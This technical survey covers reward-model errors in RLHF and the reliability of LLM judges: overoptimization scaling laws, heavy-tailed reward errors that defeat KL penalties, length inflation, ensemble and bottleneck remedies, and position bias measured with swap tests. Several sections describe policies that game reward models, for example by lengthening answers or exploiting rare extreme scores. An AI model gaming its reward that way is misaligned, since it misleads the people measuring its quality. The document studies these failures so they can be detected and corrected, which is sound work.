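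A reward model tends to make the same error each time it scores a given response. These errors act like random noise only while each new response brings a new error, and not when a whole family of responses gets the same undeserved increase in score.

### Reward overoptimization

Reward overoptimization means pushing up a reward model's score past the point where true quality starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

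The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial rise and $\beta$ the later decline, so the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More training comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, though this result may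 depend on the training settings.

The decline is informative because ordinary noise can't produce it. In Gao and colleagues' model of independent noise, which has the same arithmetic as the best-of-16 example, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Noise makes the gain smaller than the proxy score suggests but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers might always be better within the range of lengths in the training data but not beyond it.

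Their gold labels contained no noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and also tried noisy labels. They proved that the average gain in true reward, $\Delta$, satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Letting the policy drift further than the comparisons can support brings no further gain. More comparisons help slowly. If the ceiling is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises it by about 40%.

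The same upper bound holds with noisy labels, although noise can leave a policy further below it. In the experiments, the peak gain still grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$ when noise changed 33.6% of the labels. This resembles the result for random flips in verifiers. But Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, so they have not shown that the result holds for a policy in training. Neither experiment covers biases in the human raters themselves, because any preference the gold model has, such as for long answers, counts as quality.

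### When a KL penalty fails to protect quality

Noise can do more harm if it occasionally produces enormous scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty may then give no protection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The theorem applies when the starting policy's scores have a finite mean and a heavy upper tail, meaning the probability of a score above $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. The score must depend only on the finished text, and adding a given token to a text must always produce the same new text, as it does in a language model. Under these conditions, for any target score and any positive KL limit, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit. If errors cause the heavy tail and true quality is light-tailed,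 such a policy's average quality approaches a value no higher than the starting policy's as the KL divergence approaches zero.

Suppose that the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy that behaves normally but makes one response in 10,000 score above 100,000 raises its average score by about 10 points or more. Its KL divergence is about

$$0.0001 \times \ln\frac{0.0001}{10^{-15}} \approx 0.0025$$

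Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of 1.84, over 700 times that of this change. The penalty for the change is therefore very small, even though 9,999 responses in 10,000 are no better than before. If scores were normally distributed, the same change would have a KL divergence of about 500,000.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the scores have a continuous distribution. Independence is a strong condition. In an example based on theirs, quality is standard normal, and the evaluator makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. These errors average zero at every level of quality, so they count as random under the definition used so far. Yet extremely high scores go almost entirely to middling responses with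 upward errors, so very strict selection can't raise the average quality of the selected responses more than one standard deviation above the overall mean.

It is less clear whether heavy-tailed error occurs in practice. The theorem shows that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow. They tested two open reward models, of 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing extreme enough to exploit at a small KL divergence. However, these models are small and now old, and no search can cover every text. This failure can't occur when rewards are bounded, as with a verifier that returns only 0 or 1.

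Light tails also don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, since light-tailed error that is independent of quality shouldn't cause one. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on quality, and that the errors that produced the highest scores fell on bad responses.

### Growth in answer length

The clearest early evidence of an exploited bias in RLHF concerns length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks: answering general questions (WebGPT), answering technical questions (Stack) and holding a conversation (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other changes, they grouped responses into 20-token length bands and compared those from before and after training within each band. They also trained policies with a reward based only on length. The table shows win rates against the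 model before RLHF, as judged by language models.

| Task | Tokens before RLHF | Tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as the learned one. The judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight ordinary responses gave longer answers than training on length did, yet won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty led the policy to write more descriptive text, because padding would have moved it further from its starting point.

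People only slightly preferred longer answers. Always picking the longer answer matched 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Most comparisons were hard to learn from, and the few easy ones tended to favour the longer answer, so training amplified a small imbalance. Balancing the data by length worked well on Stack, where answers became shorter and beat those from standard RLHF 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

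RLHF can still lengthen answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO training roughly doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The extra length wasn't necessary for good results, since a version that rescaled the rewards to curb length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens.

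Reward models show the same bias in recent experiments. On RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.533 between answer length and a standard model's scores. Longer answers may have scored higher because they were better, but the hard part of RM-Bench rules out this explanation by making the worse answer longer and better formatted. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested a standard 2-billion-parameter reward model on this part. It chose the better answer only 33.6% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

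### What an ensemble averages out

A common remedy is to train several reward models, for instance from different random starting points, and average their scores. If each model's error has variance $v$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ models has an error variance of

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging more reward models reduces random error but not the bias they share. Errors from each model's random initialization differ between models and tend to cancel. But if five models all learned the same bonus for length from the same comparisons, their average still includes the full bonus.

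In the best-of-16 example, suppose that the noise is separate for each member and that all members share the length bias:

| Ensemble size | Quality gain, all noise | Quality gain, half length bias | Length gain, half length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Unlimited | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The ensemble helps in both cases, but with the biased evaluator it also selects more strongly for length because there is less noise. The two evaluators looked identical after one round but now give different results.

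An uncertainty penalty goes further by lowering a response's score when the ensemble's members disagree about it. This protects against responses that one member overrates, but not against those that all of them overrate, since the members then agree.

In practice, ensembles have had mixed results. Two earlier studies cited in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking. But Duan and colleagues compared ensembles with single reward models in four settings, using two small Gemma models and two amounts of data. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the ensembles' accuracy ranged from 1.2 points lower than the single models' to 2.1 points higher.

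### Filtering out irrelevant features

Information-bottleneck methods are meant to keep the reward model from learning the bias at all. Miao and colleagues train it to compress each response into a representation that keeps as much information as possible about which response people preferred and as little as possible about everything else. Duan and colleagues found that this method, InfoRM, beat a single standard model by 3.2 to 6.7 points in the same four settings. However, if length helps predict people's choices, it counts as relevant information, and the training objective favors keeping it.

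Miao and colleagues also use the compressed representation during training. They noticed that responses from policies that had begun reward hacking lay far from the starting model's responses in it, so they penalize that distance. A developer can also use the share of responses that are statistical outliers to decide when to stop training. Neither method requires knowing which feature the policy has exploited.

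These methods vary widely in how much they reduce length bias. The method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* lowered the correlation with length only from 0.533 to 0.468, yet this was the best result among the methods compared. Duan and colleagues' method, which builds the score from a small number of non-negative factors, lowered it from 0.488 to 0.123 on the hard part of RM-Bench. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, a policy trained with their reward model beat its starting model 50% of the time and lost 22% of the time. The starting model is a weak baseline, though, because a policy trained with an ordinary reward model might also have beaten it.

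### When correcting one bias creates another

The direct approach is to subtract points for length, but this can cause other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a recent reward model with length penalties of different strengths, four runs for each. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, both stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that hedging takes words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have missed the problem.

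Checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't rule this out. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a substituted bias and an overcorrection can give identical results on such a set, even if the true quality of every response is known. The outcome depends on which responses the policy writes after training, and these may not be in the set. They also re-examined a published length correction on five reward models. Across a whole benchmark, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation with length from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones.

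Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections to reward models and found that none came with enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without creating another. They recommend optimizing at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward model, then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the new responses.

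## How do repeated and swapped judgments separate noise from position bias?

Repeating a judgment with nothing changed shows how noisy an evaluator is. Swapping the order of two answers and judging them again shows whether position affects the verdict. Both tests are easy to run because they don't require a reference judgment, but they can't show that a verdict is right.

### The repeat test and the intraclass correlation

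In a repeat test, the evaluator scores each item several times with the same prompt and settings. The usual summary is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items and not from repeated judging of one item:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the items' long-run average scores, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance among repeated scores of one item. An ICC of 1 means repeats always agree. Averaging ten scores per item would raise an ICC from 0.58 to 0.93.

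*The Coin Flip Judge?* ran this test on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, using 29 questions with two answers each. Each judge scored every answer 50 times on a ten-point scale at temperature 1. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, and 44.7% of the variance in scores lay within questions. Repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which gives a single score a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. The average gap between the two answers to a question was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so a single pair of scores is weak evidence of which answer is better.

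These ICCs depend on the answers as well as the judges. Nearly all the answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there was little variance between items. On a mix of good and bad answers, the same judges would probably have had higher ICCs without being any less noisy.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* attributes the other 55.3% of the variance to real differences in quality, but a repeat test can't establish that, because a bias that raises the same items' scores on every run also adds to $\sigma_b^2$. Suppose that true quality and noise each have a variance of 1, which gives an ICC of 0.50. If the judge also rewards length, and this adds a variance of 2 unrelated to quality, its ICC rises to 0.75 even though the correlation between its scores and quality falls from 0.71 to 0.50.

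Published figures for "unexplained variance" don't always measure noise. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found that a judge's scores on five criteria left up to about 90% of the variance in its overall verdicts unexplained. This figure measures how far the verdicts depart from the judge's rubric, and they could depart from it in the same way on every run.

### Splitting the variance among items, judges and prompts

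The ICC formula allows for only one kind of error. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017), discussing a test for science and mathematics teachers, explains that classical test theory has the same limit. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, gives each source of error its own variance. To use it, researchers have every judge score every item under every wording of the instructions, on several occasions. A statistical model then estimates how much the scores vary with each factor and with combinations of factors.

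Anand's formula for comparing systems comes from this theory. For the average score on a benchmark, the version in Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also includes the wording. Leaving out temperature and some smaller terms, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{iv}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_{ij}^2}{NM} + \frac{\sigma_{vj}^2}{VM} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NVMR}$$

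for $N$ items, $V$ wordings, $M$ judges and $R$ repeats. Terms with two subscripts are interactions, such as judges' disagreements about particular items ($\sigma_{ij}^2$). As in Anand's formula, repeats reduce only the last term.

Messing applied the method to 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three judges. Differences between the judges' averages accounted for 43.8% of the variance, their disagreements about particular items for 16.7%, and combinations of wording and judge for 12.4%. Repeat noise contributed less than 0.5%, so paying to run the same judge again would have gained little. Using three judges and three wordings with no repeats would cut the standard error by a projected 49%, at nine times the cost of a single pass. A design with eight repeats and five wordings would cost 120 times as much as a single pass and cut the error by only another 5%.

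The wording of the prompt on its own also contributed less than 0.5%, but Messing's figure covers only shifts in the average score over all items. A wording can reverse many individual verdicts without moving that average, so the figure does not necessarily conflict with *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where a reworded prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those five reversals may also have been due to chance, since each majority came from 20 trials and many of the pairs were close.

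A study can estimate the variance from a source only if it varies that source, so a coefficient from one judge under one prompt can't isolate the judge's effect. In a simulation, Zhu held a judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the responses differed in quality, and the coefficient of internal consistency ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with twice the error rate of another could have almost the same coefficient (0.457 against 0.451) if the responses it judged varied more in quality.

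Repeating the judgments doesn't supply the missing variance. In a pilot by Zhu, a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores both times. Zhu proposes rewording the scoring instruction instead. In simulations of a judge whose scores changed with the wording but never between repeats, studies with 210 responses and three wordings found the wording effect on average. But 90% of the reliability estimates ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, so three wordings are too few for a precise answer.

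### The swap test

The judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* agreed with themselves on 86% of choices between two answers, but the experiment randomised the order of the answers from trial to trial, so the other 14% mixes noise with position bias. The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of questions. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the answer labelled "A", so self-preference could also explain the result.

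A swap test removes this ambiguity by showing the judge every pair of answers in both orders. If the judge prefers the same answer each time, its verdict is consistent. If its preference changes, it has chosen either the answer shown first both times or the answer shown second both times. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used an early version of the test and found that most judges favoured the answer shown first.

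In an invented example, a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and 40 of its verdicts flip. If position has no effect, the judge has the same chance $p$ of choosing answer X wherever X appears. It chooses the first place twice if it picks X when X is first and Y when Y is first, which has probability $p(1-p)$. Choosing the second place twice has the same probability. If the flips are only noise, about 20 should therefore favor the first place and about 20 the second, even if X is usually the better answer.

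If the split is 35 to 5 instead, the two-sided probability of a result at least this lopsided under noise is

$$2 \times \frac{1}{2^{40}}\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{40}{k} \approx 0.0000014$$

or about one in 700,000. The test also gives the size of the bias. The 60 consistent pairs contribute 60 choices of the first place and the 35 flips contribute 70, for a total of 130 out of 200, or 65%. This judge favours the first place by 15 percentage points.

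### Why each order should also be repeated

An even split does not prove that the flips are noise. A judge might always choose whichever essay comes first in 20 pairs of essays, and whichever program comes second in 20 pairs of programs. The flips would split 20 to 20, yet none would be random. Researchers also need to repeat each order to detect this.

Let $p_1$ be the probability that the judge picks answer X when X is first, and $p_2$ the probability that it picks X when X is second. Two runs in opposite orders disagree about the winner with probability $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$. Two runs in the same order disagree with probability $p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)$, averaged over the two orders. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

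$$(p_1 - p_2)^2$$

This is the extra disagreement that swapping causes. Because it is a square, effects in opposite directions add up instead of canceling when averaged over many pairs. In the invented example, 40% of verdicts changed after a swap. If about 40% also change when the order stays the same, the changes are noise. If only 10% do, position accounts for the other 30 percentage points, whether the original 40% split 35 to 5 or 20 to 20.

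*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) probably contains a case of position effects cancelling out, in replications of political science research. When the judge saw 493 identical comparisons again, it chose a different winner in only 1.4% of them. Swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. In the first study, the judge favored the option shown second. In the second study, its net bias was close to zero. If the judge was equally repeatable in both studies, most of the changes in the second study were position effects that cancelled out in the average.

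Repeating judgments in a single order can also hide position bias. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, compared videos edited by AI with videos edited by people. Its judge, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with itself 83% to 87% of the time when the order stayed the same, but the AI systems' win rates changed sharply when the order changed. To compare the judge with human opinion, the benchmark took a majority vote of three runs, all with the human-edited video first. The vote reduced noise without removing the judge's bias towards the video shown first.

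Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, vary the wording as well as the order and repeat every combination. This lets them estimate how much disagreement comes from wording, order, the interaction of the two, and repeat noise. Each combination needs at least two runs, because otherwise noise looks like sensitivity to wording. When they sent a Qwen judge identical prompts under different labels, the true wording effect was zero, but the uncorrected estimate was 0.041. A correction based on agreement between repeats changed the estimate to −0.005. Among the four judges they compared, repeat noise made up 76% of the disagreement for Qwen3.6 and 88% for GPT-OSS, while order was the largest source for Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

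Their experiments also show a risk in setting the temperature to 0. When they lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, the disagreement between identical runs fell from 35% to 0.6%, but the part of the disagreement due to wording rose from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points. Lowering the temperature strengthens the judge's existing preferences. If a judge picks X 60% of the time under one wording and 40% of the time under another, at temperature 0 it will always pick X under the first and Y under the second. By the same reasoning, a slight preference for the first position in an otherwise even pair can become a fixed choice that repeated judgments won't average out.

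A common remedy for position bias is to judge both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. Soumik (2026) tested this in *Judging the Judges* on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and found that it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human raters by 4.7 points, although the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. How ties are treated can also affect results. Feng and colleagues collected votes from Qwen, with equal numbers of runs in each order, and found more ties at temperature 0. Breaking ties with a coin toss instead of leaving them undecided changed the estimated effect of temperature on accuracy by almost 10 points.

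### How large position bias is

The broadest early measurements come from Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, a different paper from Soumik's. They tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a software development benchmark, and collected more than 150,000 judgments. They also ran a subset of the comparisons three times in the same order at temperature 1, and reported how often each judge gave its most common verdict. With two possible verdicts and three runs, the disagreement rate between two runs is twice the share of verdicts that depart from the majority. This allows a rough comparison of repeats and swaps on MT-Bench:

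| Judge | Winner changes on repeat | Winner changes on swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 6% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 43% |

Every judge in the table changed its verdict more often after a swap than after a repeat, so noise alone can't explain the flips. For Claude 3 Haiku, though, noise could account for about half of them.

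Shi and colleagues found that the direction of the bias changed with the task. On their scale from −1 (always choosing the answer shown first) to +1 (always choosing the one shown second), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench, while GPT-4 scored 0.02 and −0.13, respectively. The length of the prompt and of the answers had little effect.

Newer judges vary just as much in position bias. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in spring 2026. The share of comparisons won by one position differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but by 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 9.4 for DeepSeek V3.2. The last two are also recent models, though they were tested with reasoning switched off. These are net figures, so opposite biases on different questions could cancel out.

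A low figure on one benchmark also doesn't guarantee a low figure on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from 50% by only 4.1 points in that test, but it did worse on SummEval, a collection of news summaries. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran a swap test there and counted the pairs on which each judge chose the same place twice. Haiku chose the first place twice on 1 pair and the second place twice on 794. GPT-4o-mini's counts were 27 and 273. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the most even split, 38 and 68, but noise alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in 200 tests.

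Soumik concluded, by contrast, that position bias is now negligible, because five judges had a net bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured one position by 12.5 percentage points in Norman and colleagues' test. The results probably differ because Soumik put the same answer in both positions and allowed ties. A judge can easily see that identical answers are equal and call a tie, whereas position can still affect its choice between different answers of similar quality.

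Other recent studies report high flip rates but don't separate noise from bias. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses that contain advertising, found that swapping produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average across eight judges, and 24% for the best of them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Llama's rate is too high for noise alone, because a judge that chose at random among two answers and a tie would be inconsistent only two-thirds of the time.

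### Why close pairs flip more often

Position matters most when two answers are close in quality. Shi and colleagues found this across their judges. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) measured it with texts that people had already rated. They took 200 texts from CLEAR, a collection of school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 from ASAP 2.0, a collection of graded student essays. They had six judges compare the texts in both orders, then sorted the pairs by the gap in human ratings.

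| Judge and collection | Same winner, closest quarter | Same winner, farthest quarter | Flips that favour first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, CLEAR | 66% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ASAP | 62% | 84% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 14B, CLEAR | 73% | 97% | 89% |
| Ministral 3 14B, ASAP | 77% | 94% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B, CLEAR | 9% | 46% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B, ASAP | 19% | 53% | 100% |

Two of these judges switched which position they favoured between collections. GPT-5.4-mini's flips almost always favoured the first position on school texts and the second on essays, so pooling the two collections would make it look nearly unbiased. Brocai and Becker interpret flips on close pairs as indecision. Indecision may explain why position could sway the verdict, but on its own it would split the flips evenly between the two positions.

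Close pairs can have a higher flip rate even if the underlying bias is equally strong on every pair. Suppose being first always adds 1 to an answer's log-odds of winning and being second always subtracts 1. If answers X and Y are equally good, X wins 73% of the time when it is first and 27% when it is second. If X is ahead by 4 on the log-odds scale before the position effect, it wins 99% of the time when first and 95% when second. Swapping the order changes X's win rate by 46 percentage points in the first case and 4 in the second.

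Harder questions have a similar effect. Norman and colleagues found that the median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench, perhaps because they could more often tell which answer was right. Repeatability also fell slightly on average, so some of the extra flips were noise.

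Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little harm to a ranking, because it barely changes when two nearly equal texts trade places. Across their 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on the farthest pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking, while consistency on all pairs correlated at 0.56, which was not statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B kept the same winner on only 22% of all CLEAR pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet its ranking was almost as accurate.

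Brocai and Becker's argument depends on judging both orders, which turns most of these flips into ties. If a benchmark always put the same model's answers first, position bias would favour or penalise that model on every close question. They acknowledge that close pairs matter more when a leaderboard compares models of similar strength.

In training, a policy normally cannot control where its answer appears. If the developer randomises the order, position bias helps and hurts each response equally often, so it acts as noise that the policy cannot exploit. Randomising the order does not protect against a bias towards length or style, because a response has the same length and style in either position.

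## How can regression find biases in scores already collected?

A regression can estimate several biases at once from scores that an evaluator has already given. The analyst writes a formula that predicts each score from properties such as who graded the response, which model wrote it and how long it is, then finds the weights, or coefficients, that best fit the scores. Each coefficient estimates how much the score changes with one property while the other properties in the formula stay the same. If the formula leaves out something that affects the scores, such as true quality, its effect can end up in another property's coefficient and look like bias.

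### An ordered logistic model of scores

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a general framework of this kind in *Skewed Score* (2025) and presented it at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference as *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Skewed Score* illustrates it with an invented researcher, Florence, who grades 100 responses from 1 to 10 and has an LLM judge grade them too.

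Scores from 1 to 10 have an order, but the step from 5 to 6 may be a bigger improvement than the step from 9 to 10. The framework therefore assumes a continuous hidden scale, which nine cutpoints, $c_1$ to $c_9$, divide into ten scores. The position $\phi$ of a response on that scale sets the odds of each score:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}\le k)}{P(\text{score}>k)} = c_k-\phi$$

A higher $\phi$ makes high scores more likely. To compare the two graders, Florence writes

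$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X^{\text{grader}}$$

where $X^{\text{grader}}$ is +1 for the judge and −1 for Florence. The gap between them is $2\beta_1$. If it is −1, and Florence gives half of the responses an 8 or more, the judge does so for only 27% of them.

### Credible intervals and negligible differences

The framework is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior for each coefficient, usually a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and updates it with the scores to get a range of plausible values. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* recommends this approach partly because evaluation data are often scarce or noisy. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, provided that the formula and the prior are right. If the interval for the gap runs from −1.4 to −0.6, the judge is almost certainly stricter than Florence. If it runs from −0.5 to 0.7, the judge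 could be stricter or more lenient than Florence, and Florence shouldn't conclude that there is no bias.

With enough scores, an interval can exclude zero even when the difference is trivial. Florence can set a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. *Skewed Score* gives −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale as a common choice. A shift of 0.18 turns a 50% chance into 54.5%. If the whole interval lies inside the region, the two graders are equivalent for practical purposes. Florence should compare the interval for $2\beta_1$ with the region, because the +1 and −1 coding makes $\beta_1$ only half the gap between the graders.

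### Adding the evaluated model

Florence also wants to know which of two language models, A and B, is better. Each has answered the same 50 questions, so she adds a term for the model that wrote the response:

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X^{\text{grader}} + \beta_2 X^{\text{LLM}}$$

If model A is coded as +1 and model B as −1, $2\beta_2$ is A's advantage over B. A judge that is equally strict with both models doesn't distort this comparison, and the same fit measures the judge's strictness.

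A judge built on model A might be more lenient with A. To test this, Florence brings in a judge built on B as well and gives every combination of grader and model its own coefficient:

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_1[\text{grader}] + \beta_2 X^{\text{LLM}} + \beta_3[\text{grader},\text{LLM}]$$

Suppose Florence's average scores are 7 for A and 6 for B, while the first judge's are 8 and 5. Both graders average 6.5, so the judge is no more lenient overall, but it puts A ahead by 3 points while Florence puts it ahead by 1. The $\beta_3$ coefficients measure the extra 2 points, which suggest self-preference. In the paper's example, the judge built on A seemed to favour A, but the credible intervals partly overlapped, so Florence would need more data to be sure.

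This reading relies on Florence's scores being a good measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, make the dependence explicit by putting a human rating $S$ into the formula. Without its terms for the grading criterion and for favouring related models, the formula for judge $j$ is

$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j \mathbf{1}_{\text{own}} + \epsilon$$

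Here $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency, $\beta_j$ is how closely its scores follow the human ratings, and $\gamma_j$ is the bonus it gives its own responses. In one of their simulations, $\beta_j$ is 0.8 and $\gamma_j$ is 0.25, so a response that people rate 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if it didn't. If people rated the judge's own response 0.19 and the other response 0.5, both would get about 0.40, and the judge's scores alone would show no bias.

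Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied the formula to 5,364 responses from nine models, which also served as the judges. They found self-preference in some judges but not in others. Three people rated each response. All three gave the same rating 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, averaged only 0.28. Alpha can be low despite frequent agreement when most ratings are alike. Noisy human ratings only partly control for quality, so some of a strong model's real advantage can remain in $\gamma_j$ and be mistaken for self-preference.

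### Adding length and individual questions

*Skewed Score* illustrates length bias with choices between two responses. If $p$ is the probability that a grader prefers the first model listed in a pair, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1[\text{pair}] + \beta_2[\text{grader}] + \beta_3[\text{grader}]\times\text{length difference}$$

The pair coefficient measures which model the graders prefer, and $\beta_2$ measures a grader's tendency to choose the first model listed. The slope $\beta_3$ is the change in the log-odds for each extra token. Each grader has its own slope, but the regression assumes the slopes come from a common distribution, so it pulls a poorly measured slope towards the average. In the example, the judge clearly prefers longer responses.

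To see whether graders disagree about particular questions, Florence needs many responses to each one. In the paper's example, two models answer each of four questions 25 times, and she returns to scores from 1 to 10:

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_1[\text{grader}] + \beta_2 X^{\text{LLM}} + \beta_3[\text{item}] + \beta_4[\text{grader},\text{item}]$$

$\beta_1$ measures a constant difference in strictness between graders, $\beta_3$ measures whether a question gets high or low scores from everyone, and $\beta_4$ measures whether a grader is unusually strict or lenient on a particular question. Disagreement that $\beta_1$ and $\beta_4$ don't explain is left over as scatter.

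In this example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, so the graders seemed to agree less than chance would predict. But the $\beta_4$ coefficients were close to zero, while $\beta_1$ showed that people gave consistently higher scores than the judges. When the researchers removed $\beta_1$ and simulated new scores from the fitted formula, agreement rose substantially. They could therefore tell, without any regrading, that most of the disagreement came from the judges being consistently stricter than people.

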